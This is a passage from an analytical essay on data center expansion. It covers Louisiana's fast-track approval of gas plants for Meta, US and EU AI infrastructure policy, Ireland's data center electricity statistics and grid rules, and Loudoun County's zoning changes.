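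- it would be short of power for that customer without the new plant;
- the state's economic development secretary has confirmed in a letter that the customer is interested and needs the power;
- the customer's fixed payments will cover at least half of the plant's fixed costs during the contract.

The commission's staff then aim to have the application ready for a vote within eight months. *Louisiana creates fast track to approve power plants for data centers* (Muller, 2025) reports that Commissioner Jean-Paul Coussan, who proposed the directive, said it would make the quick approval for Meta easier to repeat. Coussan wanted to create jobs and show businesses that Louisiana was open to them. The commission passed the directive four to one, with Lewis against.

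The second condition does little to limit what a utility builds. If a utility signs a contract with a customer that needs as much power as a city, it will nearly always be short of power for that customer. Signing the contract can therefore create the shortage that justifies the plant, and no one has to ask first whether the state wants to serve so large a customer.

Arbaje (2026) calculates in *Louisiana's New Policy Allows Even More Data Center Costs to be Passed* that the directive could leave other customers with 75% of a plant's capital cost, because a data center could pay half the cost for 15 years of the plant's 30-year life, or a quarter of the total. Randy Young, the industrial group's lawyer, told the commissioners that a company that wanted to avoid bidding should have to pay the whole cost.

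The commission can still demand more than the minimum or refuse to approve a plant, because the directive preserves its authority to decide whether a plant is in the public interest. The directive's announcement, carried in the Minden Press-Herald's *Louisiana Public Service Commission adopts lightning amendment to accelerate job growth*, said that "speed does not replace scrutiny". The Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Undocketed Technical Conference* (2026) records that a speaker in May 2026 also said the fast track was not a way around the commission's review of costs.

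At the same December meeting, Lewis proposed a different approach, in which the staff would open a formal process, with public comment, to set general terms for how large new customers connect to the grid, get their power and share the costs. The commissioners postponed his proposal until January, on the same day they made individual approvals faster. According to Arbaje, they later postponed it again. The proposal was the nearest thing to a review of the whole field that anyone put to the commission, though it would not have limited the number of data centers in Louisiana.

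### Seven more plants

On March 27, 2026, Meta and Entergy announced an agreement for seven more gas plants, which would add 5.2 GW. The agreement more than tripled the original plan, according to Blum's *Meta orders 10 gas-fired power plants for its Hyperion AI campus* (2026). Wallace's *Meta, Entergy in deal to triple power to Hyperion data center* (2026) reported that the agreement also included 2.5 GW of solar power and put the cost of Meta's project at $27 billion. At about the same time, Meta announced a second data center beside the first, according to the Alliance for Affordable Energy's *Meta Demands More Energy & Entergy Plans for More Gas-Fired Power* (2026).

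Entergy had already broken ground on the two approved plants in Richland Parish, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Entergy Louisiana breaks ground on new state-of-the-art generation facilities*. In 2025 the commissioners could have turned Meta away before it had much to lose in Louisiana. Because they approved the first plants, they have to decide in 2026 whether to supply the rest of a partly built campus, next to power plants under construction. They will also decide under a directive that makes approval easier.

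An invented example shows how this can lead a sensible commission to a result it would have rejected at the start. Suppose the first stage of a project is worth $1 billion more to a state than it costs, and the second stage loses $2 billion. Together they lose $1 billion, so a commission that considered both would refuse or ask for better terms. If it considers only the first stage, it approves. By the time the second stage comes up, the customer may threaten to leave, which would cost the state $3 billion. The commission then approves the second stage too, because losing $2 billion is better than losing $3 billion, and the state ends up $1 billion worse off than if the project had never started.

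Nobody has shown that Louisiana is in this position, and Entergy forecasts $2.65 billion of benefits from the larger project. Building in stages also lets the commissioners learn from the first plants before they decide on the next, an advantage Lindblom would have recognized. They know, for example, that gas plants have become much more expensive. The first three were supposed to cost about $1.4 billion per gigawatt. Entergy plans to spend $12.9 billion on the next seven, according to S&P Global, or about $2.5 billion per gigawatt.

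At that price, it matters more that the plants may outlast the contract. Entergy has said that Meta will pay its full cost of service, but consumer groups dispute this. If the new contract also lasts 15 years and the plants last 30, about $6.5 billion of the plants' cost will still be unpaid when the contract ends, even if Meta pays the full cost every year until then. If Meta paid only the minimum that the directive allows, other customers would be left with about $9.7 billion. Any termination fee or renewal would change these sums.

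The commission has passed up some chances to learn more. In April 2026 it voted 4-1 to consider the seven plants without a formal recommendation from a judge, according to Development Docket's *Louisiana Regulators Vote 4-1 to Fast-Track 5,200 MW of New Gas Plants* (2026), a summary of local newspaper reports. In August a judge recommended allowing subpoenas for information on jobs and power demand at Meta's data centers, but the commissioners rejected the recommendation 3-1 (McEwen, *Louisiana PSC kills ruling that would force Meta to turn over key*, 2026). That information would have helped them judge the main benefit supporters expect and how much larger the campus might become.

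### Overruns, tracked changes and a lawsuit

Hawkins (2026) reported in *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar* that by November 2026 one of the plants for Meta was over its original budget. Hand had told the commissioners in August 2025 that Entergy had fixed the price of the turbines and other major equipment, but not of all the labor, concrete and steel. He also said Meta's minimum bill would rise to cover any overruns before the plants opened. That protects other customers during the contract, but not afterward. With straight-line depreciation, each extra $100 million of construction cost leaves another $50 million undepreciated after 15 years.

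Hand gave evidence to the commission, and *Tracked changes* (Hawkins, 2026) reported that he also twice wrote motions for commissioners or suggested changes to them, in support of projects for Meta and the carmaker Hyundai. This doesn't show that the commissioners voted against their own judgment. Campbell, for example, had argued for the Meta project at length and in his own words. But in both cases, a company with money at stake helped decide what the commissioners were voting on.

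On November 9, 2026, opponents filed a lawsuit against the fast-track directive (WBRZ (2026), *Lawsuit challenges Louisiana PSC fast-track rule for AI data centers*). They include landowners who say Entergy is threatening to use eminent domain, the legal power to take private land in return for payment, to build power lines for Meta (Hawkins (2026), *Entergy wants their land for Meta’s power lines*). *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote* (Hawkins, 2026) reported on December 2 that groups had asked a judge to stop the vote on the seven plants. The groups say the commission adopted the fast track without telling the public.

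At least one advocacy group did know about it. The Alliance for Affordable Energy's *Large Load & Lightning Directives* (2025) discussed both Coussan's and Lewis's proposals two days before the vote, and the group's director spoke at the meeting. But this didn't amount to proper public notice. Arbaje counted three people who came to comment, and argued that anyone who couldn't attend in person effectively had no way to be heard.

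As of December 5, no ruling had been reported, and the vote was still set for December 16. If a judge strikes down the directive, Entergy could probably still apply under the older rules or ask for another exemption like the one it got in 2025. The delay would give the commissioners more time to examine the whole campus, but construction on its first part would continue.

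## Government pledges: open decisions to build, with little said about direction

On July 23, 2025, four weeks before Louisiana's commissioners first voted on gas plants for Meta, President Trump signed an order to speed up data center construction in the United States. At a summit in Paris that February, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had announced €200 billion of investment in AI. Both acted in public and gave their reasons. If governments openly chose to build, it seems wrong to say that small commitments settled the course of AI without an explicit decision.

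The objection is right about parts of the course, since both leaders clearly chose to build more computing capacity and strengthen their position against foreign rivals. They were much less clear about how much capacity would be enough or what would make them stop.

### The American plan and the permitting order

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) in the same month as the order. In it, three senior advisers to Trump described AI as a race for "global dominance" and argued that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards. They summed up their approach to data centers and power as "Build, Baby, Build!" The plan's recommendations to federal agencies include exempting more data centers from full environmental review, offering federal land, and keeping existing power plants from closing early.

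Trump's order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), turned some of these recommendations into instructions. A project qualifies for help if it adds more than 100 MW of electricity demand, if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million, or if it protects national security. A single building at Abilene would meet the electricity threshold. Four cabinet secretaries can designate other projects.

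The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the effects of their major actions before taking them. Trump told agencies to look for more kinds of data center work they could exempt. He also told them to presume that a loan or grant for less than half of a project's cost doesn't give the government enough control to require a study. Under that presumption, a $4.9 billion federal loan toward a $10 billion campus would not normally trigger a study.

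The order also favors certain kinds of power. The equipment it covers includes gas turbines, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment, and other "dispatchable baseload" sources, which can run steadily and on demand. Wind and solar are not on the list. Trump therefore openly made a choice about what should power AI that Louisiana's commissioners had to make one plant at a time.

Trump's order requires officials to assess how ten years of common construction work at qualifying projects, taken together, would affect endangered species. The purpose is to save time, but the method is close to Etzioni's wide-angle camera. The order doesn't require a similar assessment of how much capacity the country should have. It sets no total, no pace for AI abilities and no condition for stopping, and the plan's chapter on infrastructure has no target in gigawatts.

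### What Congress voted on

Neither the plan nor the order needed a vote in Congress. Trump relied on his powers as president and on existing laws, such as the Clean Water Act of 1972 and a 2015 transportation act that created a faster permit process for large projects. Congress passed these laws before anyone was planning AI data centers of several gigawatts, but it normally grants powers in general terms, and presidents use them in situations nobody foresaw.

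Congress voted for a tax break that helps data centers. In *The Big AI State*, a policy brief from the research institute Data & Society, Chen points out that the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 again lets companies deduct the full cost of qualifying equipment at once instead of over several years. Chen also reports that the administration used money from the CHIPS and Science Act to buy 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel. Congress had voted to support American chip manufacturing, and the administration decided to take shares in return.

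The tax break is probably worth less to developers than speed. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, modeled a typical 100 MW American data center worth about $10 billion over its life. Without the deduction, it would be worth $61 million less. A three-month delay would cost $178 million, and a one-year delay would cost $543 million. If the president's order saves a project even three months, it is worth almost three times as much to the developer as the deduction that Congress approved. But the order may save almost no time for a data center on private land that needs few federal permits.

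An executive order is also legally easy to undo. Trump's order revoked one that President Biden had signed on the same subject six months earlier, and the next president could revoke Trump's. As Chen notes, Biden had also wanted to lease federal land for AI, so presidents from both parties had chosen that part of the policy.

### Federal land in Kentucky, South Carolina and Tennessee

The day after Trump signed the order, the Energy Department named four of its sites for AI data centers: Paducah in Kentucky, Savannah River in South Carolina, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the Idaho National Laboratory. The largest lease so far is at a fifth site, the former uranium plant in Pike County, Ohio, where OpenAI has rented about 8 GW.

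Of the original four sites, Paducah is the furthest along among those with public plans. The US Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), published in July, describes a 1.8 GW campus there, with more than $100 billion of private money and completion expected in 2031. The energy company NextEra plans 2 GW of gas plants and up to 2.6 GW of batteries. The department presents the extra capacity as a benefit to the regional grid, but batteries only store electricity, so the gas plants will have at most 0.2 GW to spare when the campus uses its full 1.8 GW. Kentucky's utility commission still has to approve the agreement to supply the power.

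The other sites show that the government can change its mind before it signs. At Savannah River, it had only chosen a company, Amentum, to negotiate a lease, according to World Nuclear News (*Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project*, 2026). At Oak Ridge, the department asked developers for proposals and then didn't accept them, Pounds reported in August 2026 (*DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*).

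The policy of using federal land for data centers is public, but one of its aims is to give residents less say over them. SEJ's news digest *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026) reported that officials wanted to speed up AI development and overcome growing local opposition to data centers.

Trump's term ends in January 2029, about two years before the Paducah campus is due to be finished. A successor could revoke the order in a day but would inherit the agreements made under it and perhaps a half-built campus with its own gas plants.

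### What became of Europe's €200 billion

The €200 billion that von der Leyen announced combined several kinds of funding. Open Future's *Who Controls Europe's AI Future?* (2026) separates them and traces how the public part was written into law. The EU planned to spend some of the money on "gigafactories", its name for very large AI data centers.

| Amount | What it was | Position in late 2026 |
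|---|---|---|
| €150 billion | Pledge by companies in the European AI Champions Initiative | A voluntary promise, which the EU cannot deliver itself |
| €50 billion | Public part, through a program called InvestAI | A headline figure that includes the next row |
| €20 billion | Share of the public part for four or five gigafactories | The EU is now seeking up to seven, with about €10 billion of public money |
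| Up to €4.12 billion | EU contribution to gigafactories | In law since January 2026 |
| €1 billion | EU money for the first phase | Committed, for computing that doesn't exist yet |

The €10 billion reported in ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) probably consists of €5 billion from the EU and €5 billion from member states. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that €4 billion of the EU's share depends on its next long-term budget, which begins in 2028 and which governments have yet to adopt. That leaves €1 billion of EU money for now. Member states must at least match whatever the EU pays, so they would add at least another €1 billion.

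Even this money pays for computing time, not construction. The EU will contract to buy time worth up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment. For €4 billion of equipment, the EU would buy up to €680 million of time, and member states would buy at least as much as the EU. Private investors have to build the site first, but they can borrow against these contracts, much as US developers borrow against a lease signed by Microsoft.

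By December 2026, the EU hadn't chosen anyone to build a gigafactory. It had received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in June 2025, the month the first Nvidia chips arrived at Abilene, but the formal call for bids came more than a year later. The EuroHPC JU, which buys supercomputers for the EU and its partner countries, set a deadline of November 12. It expected to make its selection in early 2027 and sites to start running within 18 months of that (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026).

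In October, the Commission extended the deadline to December 3 after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids is weak evidence that companies weren't interested, because the original deadline was still three weeks away and bidders for large contracts often wait until the last few days. On November 5, the organizers moved the deadline for one of the call's two parts again, to February 4, 2027. They did so because member states needed time to complete their budget procedures and promise their share, according to the EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

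The delay is awkward for a program meant to help Europe catch up, but it is part of making an explicit public decision. Member state governments adopted a regulation that limits the EU's share and requires a company based and controlled in the EU to lead each group of builders. National authorities are now deciding whether to pay. Since no one has signed a contract to build, they could still stop at very little cost, and they will have another chance to do so with the next EU budget.

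So far, though, Europe's decision has committed very little. The EU's €1 billion is about a thousandth of what Alphabet alone had agreed to buy by September 2026. Each gigafactory was originally meant to have just over 100,000 advanced chips, so seven would have fewer than two campuses the size of Abilene. Companies make the largest commitments, and they don't need a regulation to do so.

### Which parts of the course did they choose?

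| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | More than any rival, with no total in the order | Up to seven gigafactories, with no limit on other data centers |
| Power | Gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal favored | Efficient use of energy and water |
| Ownership | Private companies using American technology | Groups led by EU companies, mostly using American chips |
| Pace of AI abilities | Faster than competitors | Enough computing to train the most advanced models |
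| Conditions for stopping | None in the order | Most of the EU money depends on the next budget |

Europe's choice of ownership leaves room for continued dependence on American companies. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, notes that the chips will still be American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure a supply, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. The call also allows hyperscalers to be the main early customers, and Open Future found that the services they run there may be exempt from the rules meant to keep the sites under European control. The program is meant to reduce dependence on American companies, but it could help pay for their computing.

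Open Future also argues, more broadly, that the EU is building before it knows what European companies and researchers will need, and assumes they will want very large training sites. Once the sites exist, developers have a reason to make the kind of AI that uses them. On this view, the EU is choosing a direction for AI but presenting the choice as a matter of supplying computing power.

American policy leaves the total open for a different reason. Its goal is to stay ahead, which has no end point if the other side wants to catch up. Suppose, with invented figures, that one country wants 20% more capacity than its rival, and the rival wants to draw level. They start with 12 GW and 10 GW. The rival builds up to 12, the leader responds with 14.4, and the rival matches it. Each round adds 20% to both totals, so both more than double in four rounds, and no amount satisfies both countries. A voter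 who supported staying ahead at the start could be appalled by the total ten rounds later.

Chen, a critic of the policy, agrees with its defenders that the government is acting deliberately. Chen describes a state using land, money and permits to organize an industry. But Chen observes that when the United States turned out to have too little power for the forecast demand, the government looked for ways to supply more instead of reconsidering the upper limit on resource use.

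### The case for democracies to build first

Governments rarely set a total when they choose a direction. A government that wants more people to own homes doesn't fix the number of houses, and few people would call the policy illegitimate for that reason. It would be unfair to demand a separate vote on every gigawatt. Trump won an election and published his plan, and his successor can replace it. In Europe, national governments adopted the regulation together.

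Democracies also have a strategic reason to move quickly. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the countries hosting the data centers will shape who controls AI, what values it reflects and how people use it. If authoritarian governments took the lead, they could use AI for repression at home and military dominance abroad. They are also more likely to suppress dissent and hide failures, which would raise the risk of a catastrophic accident. If this is right, a democracy that spent years debating how much capacity is ideal might lose its influence over AI.

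Having the machines in its own country gives a government some control. For example, the White House recommended agreements that would guarantee the Defense Department priority access to computing in a national emergency. Such agreements would be much harder to enforce in another country.

But the strategic argument weakens the comparison with housing. If AI could change the balance of world power or cause a catastrophe, its scale and pace matter far more than the number of houses, and a government has more reason to consider them explicitly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that the need is "not for an overall acceleration in the AI buildout", but for democracies to gain relative to their rivals. Tighter controls on chip exports, which are also in the White House plan, could achieve some of that without adding capacity at home.

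The argument also supports building in some places more than others. In 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's most powerful AI computing and the European Union less than 5%, so another campus in Finland or Canada would do more to spread capacity among democracies than another in Texas. In the Carnegie model, the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies, ranks alongside the United States as the most attractive place to build. Chen reports that OpenAI announced a 1 GW project there less than a week after the Trump administration agreed to give the country access to leading American chips. The project may strengthen American companies, but it puts the computing capacity outside the democratic world.

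A government can approve projects quickly and still set conditions. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend faster approval for projects that meet certain standards, such as using clean energy or paying for improvements to the grid. In their model, doubling the price of electricity costs a data center $441 million over its life, about $100 million less than a one-year delay. So if a government could save a developer a year, it could require much more expensive power and still leave the developer better off. Trump's order offers faster permits based mainly on a project's size.

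## Ireland: a national statistic that made the total visible

In 2025, data centers used 23% of Ireland's metered electricity, up from 5% ten years earlier. All the country's urban households together used 18%. The Central Statistics Office (CSO) publishes the data center figure every year, so Ireland is a good test of whether officials act once everyone can see a total. The utilities regulator restricted new connections as the total grew, but it did so in November 2021, two months before the CSO published its first figure.

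Data centers reached this size one application at a time. Each data center needed planning permission for its buildings and a connection to the grid, either from EirGrid, which runs the high-voltage network, or from ESB Networks, which runs the local one. According to the law firm Philip Lee, the rules before 2021 set no limit on where data centers could connect, and developers could choose whether to offer their own generators.

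The government welcomed the industry openly. It issued a statement on the role of data centers in 2018, and Eamon Ryan, a former environment minister, later defended his part in making Ireland "the world's leading centre of data centres", according to The Irish Times' *Data centres accounted for more than fifth of Ireland’s electricity usage* (2025). As in Washington and Brussels, politicians chose to build without deciding how much electricity the centers should use in total. In 2018 the CSO had not yet published any figures on the industry's electricity use.

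### Finding data centers among 2.6 million meters

The table gives the CSO's series as of July 2026, in gigawatt-hours (GWh). One GWh is the energy that a gigawatt of power delivers in an hour.

| Year | Data centers | All other customers | Data centers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,240 | 23,360 | 5% |
| 2016 | 1,482 | 23,874 | 6% |
| 2017 | 1,762 | 23,963 | 7% |
| 2018 | 2,182 | 24,548 | 8% |
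| 2019 | 2,490 | 24,015 | 9% |
| 2020 | 3,030 | 24,025 | 11% |
| 2021 | 4,012 | 24,493 | 14% |
| 2022 | 5,273 | 24,551 | 18% |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 24,242 | 21% |
| 2024 | 6,973 | 24,930 | 22% |
| 2025 | 7,663 | 25,324 | 23% |

Everyone else's use rose by only 8% over the decade, so data centers account for about three-quarters of the growth in metered consumption.

Electricity meters don't record what a building is for, so the CSO's statisticians have to work out which ones belong to data centers. The background notes to *Metered Electricity Consumption by Data Centres increased by 10% in 2025* explain that they used their legal powers to get readings for about 2.6 million meters. They search for the names of known operators, examine heavy users in certain business parks, and check every meter that records more than 1 GWh a year, equivalent to a constant load of about 114 kilowatts. They exclude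 heavy users that aren't data centers, such as cement works.

The method is imperfect because there is no agreed definition of a data center, and the search can miss a new one while its consumption is still low. But the errors seem small, since more than four years of revisions have raised the CSO's first figure for 2020 consumption only from 3,019 GWh to 3,030 GWh. The work was worth doing because no one else seems to have kept such a count. As late as 2023, The Irish Times' *Up to 82 data centres operating in Republic* quoted a complaint that "no entity has oversight" of exactly what data centers were using.

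The series doesn't separate AI from other computing, and much of the growth came too early for AI to explain it. About 63% of the increase between 2015 and 2025 had happened by the end of 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November of that year. The electricity industry's association, EAI (2021), stressed the benefits of cloud computing when it wrote to the regulator about data centers. Ireland therefore helps show how a country notices a growing load, but it is weak evidence of a commitment to AI in particular.

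A total is also easier to see in a small country. If the 1.2 GW Stargate campus at Abilene ran at full power all year, it would use about 10,500 GWh, which is nearly a third of Ireland's metered consumption but well under 1% of America's.

### The warning came before the statistic

On May 27, 2021, EirGrid wrote to the regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), about the number of data centers applying to connect. It warned that data centers could account for 25% to 33% of Irish electricity demand by 2030 and that this threatened the security of supply, according to *Security of Supply and Data Centre Connections*, a summary by the law firm Matheson.

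Twelve days later the CRU opened a consultation on three options. It rejected doing nothing because demand would outstrip supply and cause blackouts. It also rejected a moratorium because it saw other ways to manage demand. Philip Lee adds that a moratorium would have gone against government policy. The third option was to let data centers connect if they met certain criteria, and the CRU adopted it in a direction on November 23. EirGrid and ESB Networks had to consider whether an applicant was in a part of the grid short of capacity, whether it would bring its own generators or storage, and whether it could cut its power use when asked.

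Silicon Republic's *Irish data centre power consumption rose 144pc since 2015, CSO reports* (2022) confirms that the CSO released its first figures on January 20, 2022, so the published share can't have prompted the earlier direction. The warning about shortages had already drawn attention to data centres' electricity use. Climate targets were part of the background, since the consultation paper mentioned Ireland's aim of getting 70% of its electricity from renewable sources by 2030. But the legal duty behind the CRU's proposal was to protect supply, and the trade publication Capacity wrote that the decision wasn't about emissions.

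EirGrid's warning did include a share of national demand, but that figure was a forecast, which EirGrid was well placed to make because developers had to apply to it for large connections. A percentage in a statistical release doesn't oblige anyone to act, but EirGrid's forecast came with a warning of blackouts, which the CRU had a duty to prevent. That probably helps explain why the direction came only six months after the letter.

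The CSO's figures might still have helped if they had come sooner. The meter readings it used go back to 2015, and data centers' electricity use had already doubled by 2019. Two years before EirGrid wrote its letter, anyone with those figures could have asked how much more electricity data centers would come to use.

### Consumption nearly doubled after the halt

CRU commissioner Jim Gannon said that the 2021 direction "accommodates growth in the sector", according to Silicon Republic's *New directions for grid operators on data centre applications*. The CRU had formally rejected a moratorium, but in practice EirGrid stopped offering new connections around Dublin. *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*, by the law firm William Fry, describes the effect as a de facto moratorium because the criteria were so hard to meet.

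Even so, data centers used 91% more electricity in 2025 than in 2021. The direction applied to new connections, and existing ones had plenty of spare capacity. According to Capacity, Irish data centers offered about 900 MW in mid-2021, and eight more projects, with another 255 MW, were under construction. Data centers used 4,012 GWh that year, an average of 458 MW, or about half the available capacity. By 2025 the average had reached 875 MW, still well below the 1,155 MW total for the existing data centers and the eight projects.

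All the growth since the direction could therefore have come from data centers that were open or under construction before it. This comparison is rough, because the trade press may measure capacity differently from how the CSO measures consumption. Growth slowed from 31% in 2022 to 10% in 2025. The direction may be part of the reason, but growth would also slow as the existing buildings filled up.

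Meanwhile, Ireland had to avoid power shortages. The Irish Times' *Electricity consumed by data centres jumps by 144% in five years* reported that the CRU had ordered temporary generators and that coal- and oil-burning plants at Moneypoint and Tarbert might have to run past their closing dates. Data centers were only part of the cause, since some planned power plants had never been built. But the connections that EirGrid had approved one by one were now affecting which old plants the country could close.

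Contracts also committed Ireland to much more growth. In December 2025 the CRU cited an EirGrid forecast that, with the demand already under contract, data centers' electricity use would rise from 9,400 GWh in 2025 to 14,600 GWh in 2034, or 31% of national demand. The 2025 figure is well above the 7,663 GWh that the CSO later measured, so EirGrid either counts differently or expected faster growth. If the forecast for 2034 is right, data centers will still reach the kind of share that alarmed EirGrid in 2021, only a few years later than it expected then.

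### New rules for new data centers

The CRU replaced the 2021 direction on December 12, 2025, almost four years after the CSO's first release. In that time, the latest published share doubled from 11% to 22%. The new policy made it easier to connect, but on demanding terms.

A new data center must provide generators or storage, on its site or nearby, that match the maximum power it may draw from the grid. It must sell that capacity into the wholesale electricity market, which helps the grid and may earn the developer money. The data center must also meet at least 80% of its annual demand from new renewable projects in the Republic of Ireland that have had no state support. Developers have six years to get these projects running.

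Suppose a data center has a 100 MW connection and uses 80% of it on average, or about 700 GWh a year. It would need 100 MW of generators or storage and 560 GWh a year of new renewable power. Supplying that power from wind would take about 213 MW of turbines, if they produce 30% of their maximum output over a year. The renewable requirement applies to the annual total, so the data center could burn gas on a still day and make up for it on a windy one. For the first six years it might have little or no new wind power.

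EirGrid's procedure for applying the policy, *Data Centre Connection Offer Process and Policy Version 3* (2026), is dated May 20, 2026, seven weeks after the CRU's deadline. Applications that were made before the policy came out and are still in progress stay under the 2021 criteria, according to EirGrid's *Data Centre Technical Assessment* (2026).

Three environmental groups have challenged the policy because it lets data centers rely on fossil fuels, and the High Court began hearing the case in November 2026 (The Irish Times' *High Court begins hearing challenge to data centre energy policy* (2026)). The CRU's lawyers denied that it had broken climate law and argued that its primary role is to protect the supply of electricity (The Irish Times' *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework* (2026)). Whether or not that argument succeeds in court,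 it fits what the CRU did in 2021. The CRU did its job by acting when data centers endangered supply, but it was not responsible for deciding how many data centers Ireland should have.

The CRU's policy sets conditions for each data center but no national total. When the CRU announced the policy, it called for a "State-led approach" with development targets and planning for where data centers should go, and offered to help. The CRU had noticed the problem and was in effect asking the government to make the fundamental decision.

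### Did the restrictions cost Ireland investment?

IDA Ireland, the state agency that courts foreign companies, said investors were worried about data centers being "scapegoated" for a wider electricity supply crisis. In October 2026, *Data centre policies risk decline in tech industry*, in The Irish Times, reported the argument that grid connection delays deter developers from investing in Ireland. A lobbyist said the "stroke of a pen" could solve the problems.

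Ireland has very likely lost some projects, because a company that can't connect in Dublin can build in another country. But the rules are only partly to blame. If EirGrid was right about shortages in 2021, it couldn't have supplied every applicant whatever the CRU decided. Changing the rules would not have fixed those shortages quickly, because power plants and lines take years to build. Microsoft pulled out of the Loughton project in England because of a late grid connection, even though no moratorium was in place there.

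The loss to Ireland isn't necessarily a loss to the industry. If a company that was refused permission to build in Dublin builds the same data center in Spain, the restriction has changed where the computing is and perhaps what powers it, but not how much there is.

### Dangers that the share doesn't show

In June 2026, peak demand from Irish data centers reached 1,000 MW. *Data centre power demand hits 1,000MW blackout risk safety threshold* (Sargent, 2026) describes this as the level above which a sudden drop in their demand could black out the whole system. The public learned of the figure in October, through documents released under freedom of information law.

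When a fault makes the grid's voltage dip, many data centers switch almost instantly to their own backup power, which is a sensible way to protect their computers. A grid has to keep supply and demand in balance, and it can cope with losing one data center's demand but may not cope if most of them switch at once. Arthur Cox's *New requirements for transmission connected demand facilities* (2026) gives a slightly lower limit, 900 MW of lost demand, and reports that the CRU was consulting on a change to the grid's technical rules. No single data center comes close to that limit, so studying each one separately would not reveal the problem.

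Demand is also growing on the gas network, where the CSO's electricity series may not capture it. A data center that generates its own electricity from gas may draw less through the meters that the CSO examines, and both the 2021 and 2025 rules favor applicants with their own generators. According to CRU analysis in The Irish Times' *Data centres in Ireland to get cut-price gas* (2026), 17 planned data centers would need as much gas as 2.6 million homes, and it would be hard to find enough in extreme cold. This time the regulator is trying to set the terms before most of the demand arrives. It has proposed that large new industrial customers, apart from certain power plants, be required to accept interruptions to their gas supply.

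## Local approvals and local refusals in the United States

In the United States, whether a data center goes ahead often depends on a county board, a zoning office or a town's voters, whereas Ireland's regulator could restrict new connections across the whole country. Loudoun County, Virginia, near Washington, D.C., had more than 250 data centers by July 2026, according to States Newsroom's *Loudoun County, other Virginia localities consider hitting the brakes* (2026). The area around Ashburn, in the east of the county, has the world's largest concentration of them (D.C. Bar's *Data Center Boom*).

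For years, Loudoun County allowed data centers "by right" in some zoning districts. Its elected Board of Supervisors had adopted an ordinance that listed what owners could build in each district, and county staff had to approve any plan that met the requirements. The county explained this to worried residents in a 2024 notice, which added that neither the board nor its Planning Commission reviewed such applications. Other projects, such as those that required rezoning, did need the board's approval. Once an owner had that approval, state law might protect the project from later changes to the rules.

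The supervisors had therefore decided where data centers could go, but not how many there should be or how much power they should use. GlobeSt's *restrictions placed on new data centers in virginia* (2022) reported that single projects now needed 60 MW or more, twice the earlier norm. Two buildings of the same size in the same district could pass the same zoning check even if one used twice as much electricity as the other. Northern Virginia's data centers then had 1.9 GW of capacity, and developers were planning another 1.5 GW. That year the local utility, Dominion Energy, announced that it was short of capacity for new data centers in eastern Loudoun. This stunned developers, who said Dominion had assured them of power. A zoning check could not have caught the shortage, because it doesn't establish whether the grid can supply a building.

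### Loudoun changes its rules

On March 18, 2025, Loudoun County's supervisors voted 7-2 to end by-right approval for data centers. A developer now needs a special exception, which involves public hearings before the Planning Commission and the board, according to McGuireWoods' *Loudoun County Eliminates By-Right Use for Data Centers, Increasing Development Hurdles* (2025).

The same evening, the supervisors exempted many of the applications they had received before February 12, 2025. That vote was much closer, at 5-4, according to the county administrator's *Action Report of the March 18, 2025, Board of Supervisors Business Meeting* (Hemstreet, 2025). Supervisor Juli Briskman tried to remove the exemption for applications that staff approve, and lost by one vote. The supervisors also approved an electrical substation in the same vote as two "Watch for Children" road signs.

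Some exempt projects were still unbuilt 18 months later. On September 1, 2026, the board considered a resolution to put an expiration date on 23 of them, but it delayed the vote and asked the county attorney for a legal opinion (FOX 5 DC's *Loudoun County delays vote on proposal*).

The supervisors were also looking for a way to stop new applications. On July 22 they had voted 6-1 to study a pause that would last until they finished revising the county's data center rules in spring 2027. Venable's *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026) reports that County Attorney Leo Rogers told them that Virginia law allows moratoria only in narrow circumstances. The county had told residents much the same in 2024.

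Loudoun County's board adopted a pause anyway on November 17, by seven votes to one with one abstention, according to EcoPortal's *Loudoun County en Virginia frena durante un año la aprobación* (2026). EcoPortal and Cornfield (2026), in *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*, reported that it lasts 12 months, but Yurrita (2026), in *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications*, reported ten. The pause covers applications for data centers and substations that need a board vote, and the board can make exceptions for grid reliability. It probably doesn't cover applications that staff can still approve under the 2025 exemption, and it doesn't affect projects with protected rights or data centers already running. As in Ireland, the total can keep growing for years while the county considers no new proposals.

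The board's authority over electricity is also limited. On November 5, less than two weeks before the pause, it voted 6-3 to let Dominion build a substation in Sterling. All Virginia News' *Loudoun supervisors approve Dominion Golden Substation 6-3* (2026) explains that the board can approve or refuse the substation but not the power lines that connect to it. Virginia's State Corporation Commission had already approved lines for the substation.

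Dominion won the vote after it agreed to connect a nearby Vantage data center to the grid in about two years. Vantage had learned that Dominion couldn't supply the site until 2040, so it was running the data center on gas turbines around the clock, and neighbors complained of noise and fumes. The turbines would come down once the site was connected. Opponents on the board objected to tying the substation to relief for those residents. By November, the supervisors could no longer decide whether Vantage should have built there, and the available remedy for a data center without grid power was to expand the grid.

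### How an auction spreads the cost

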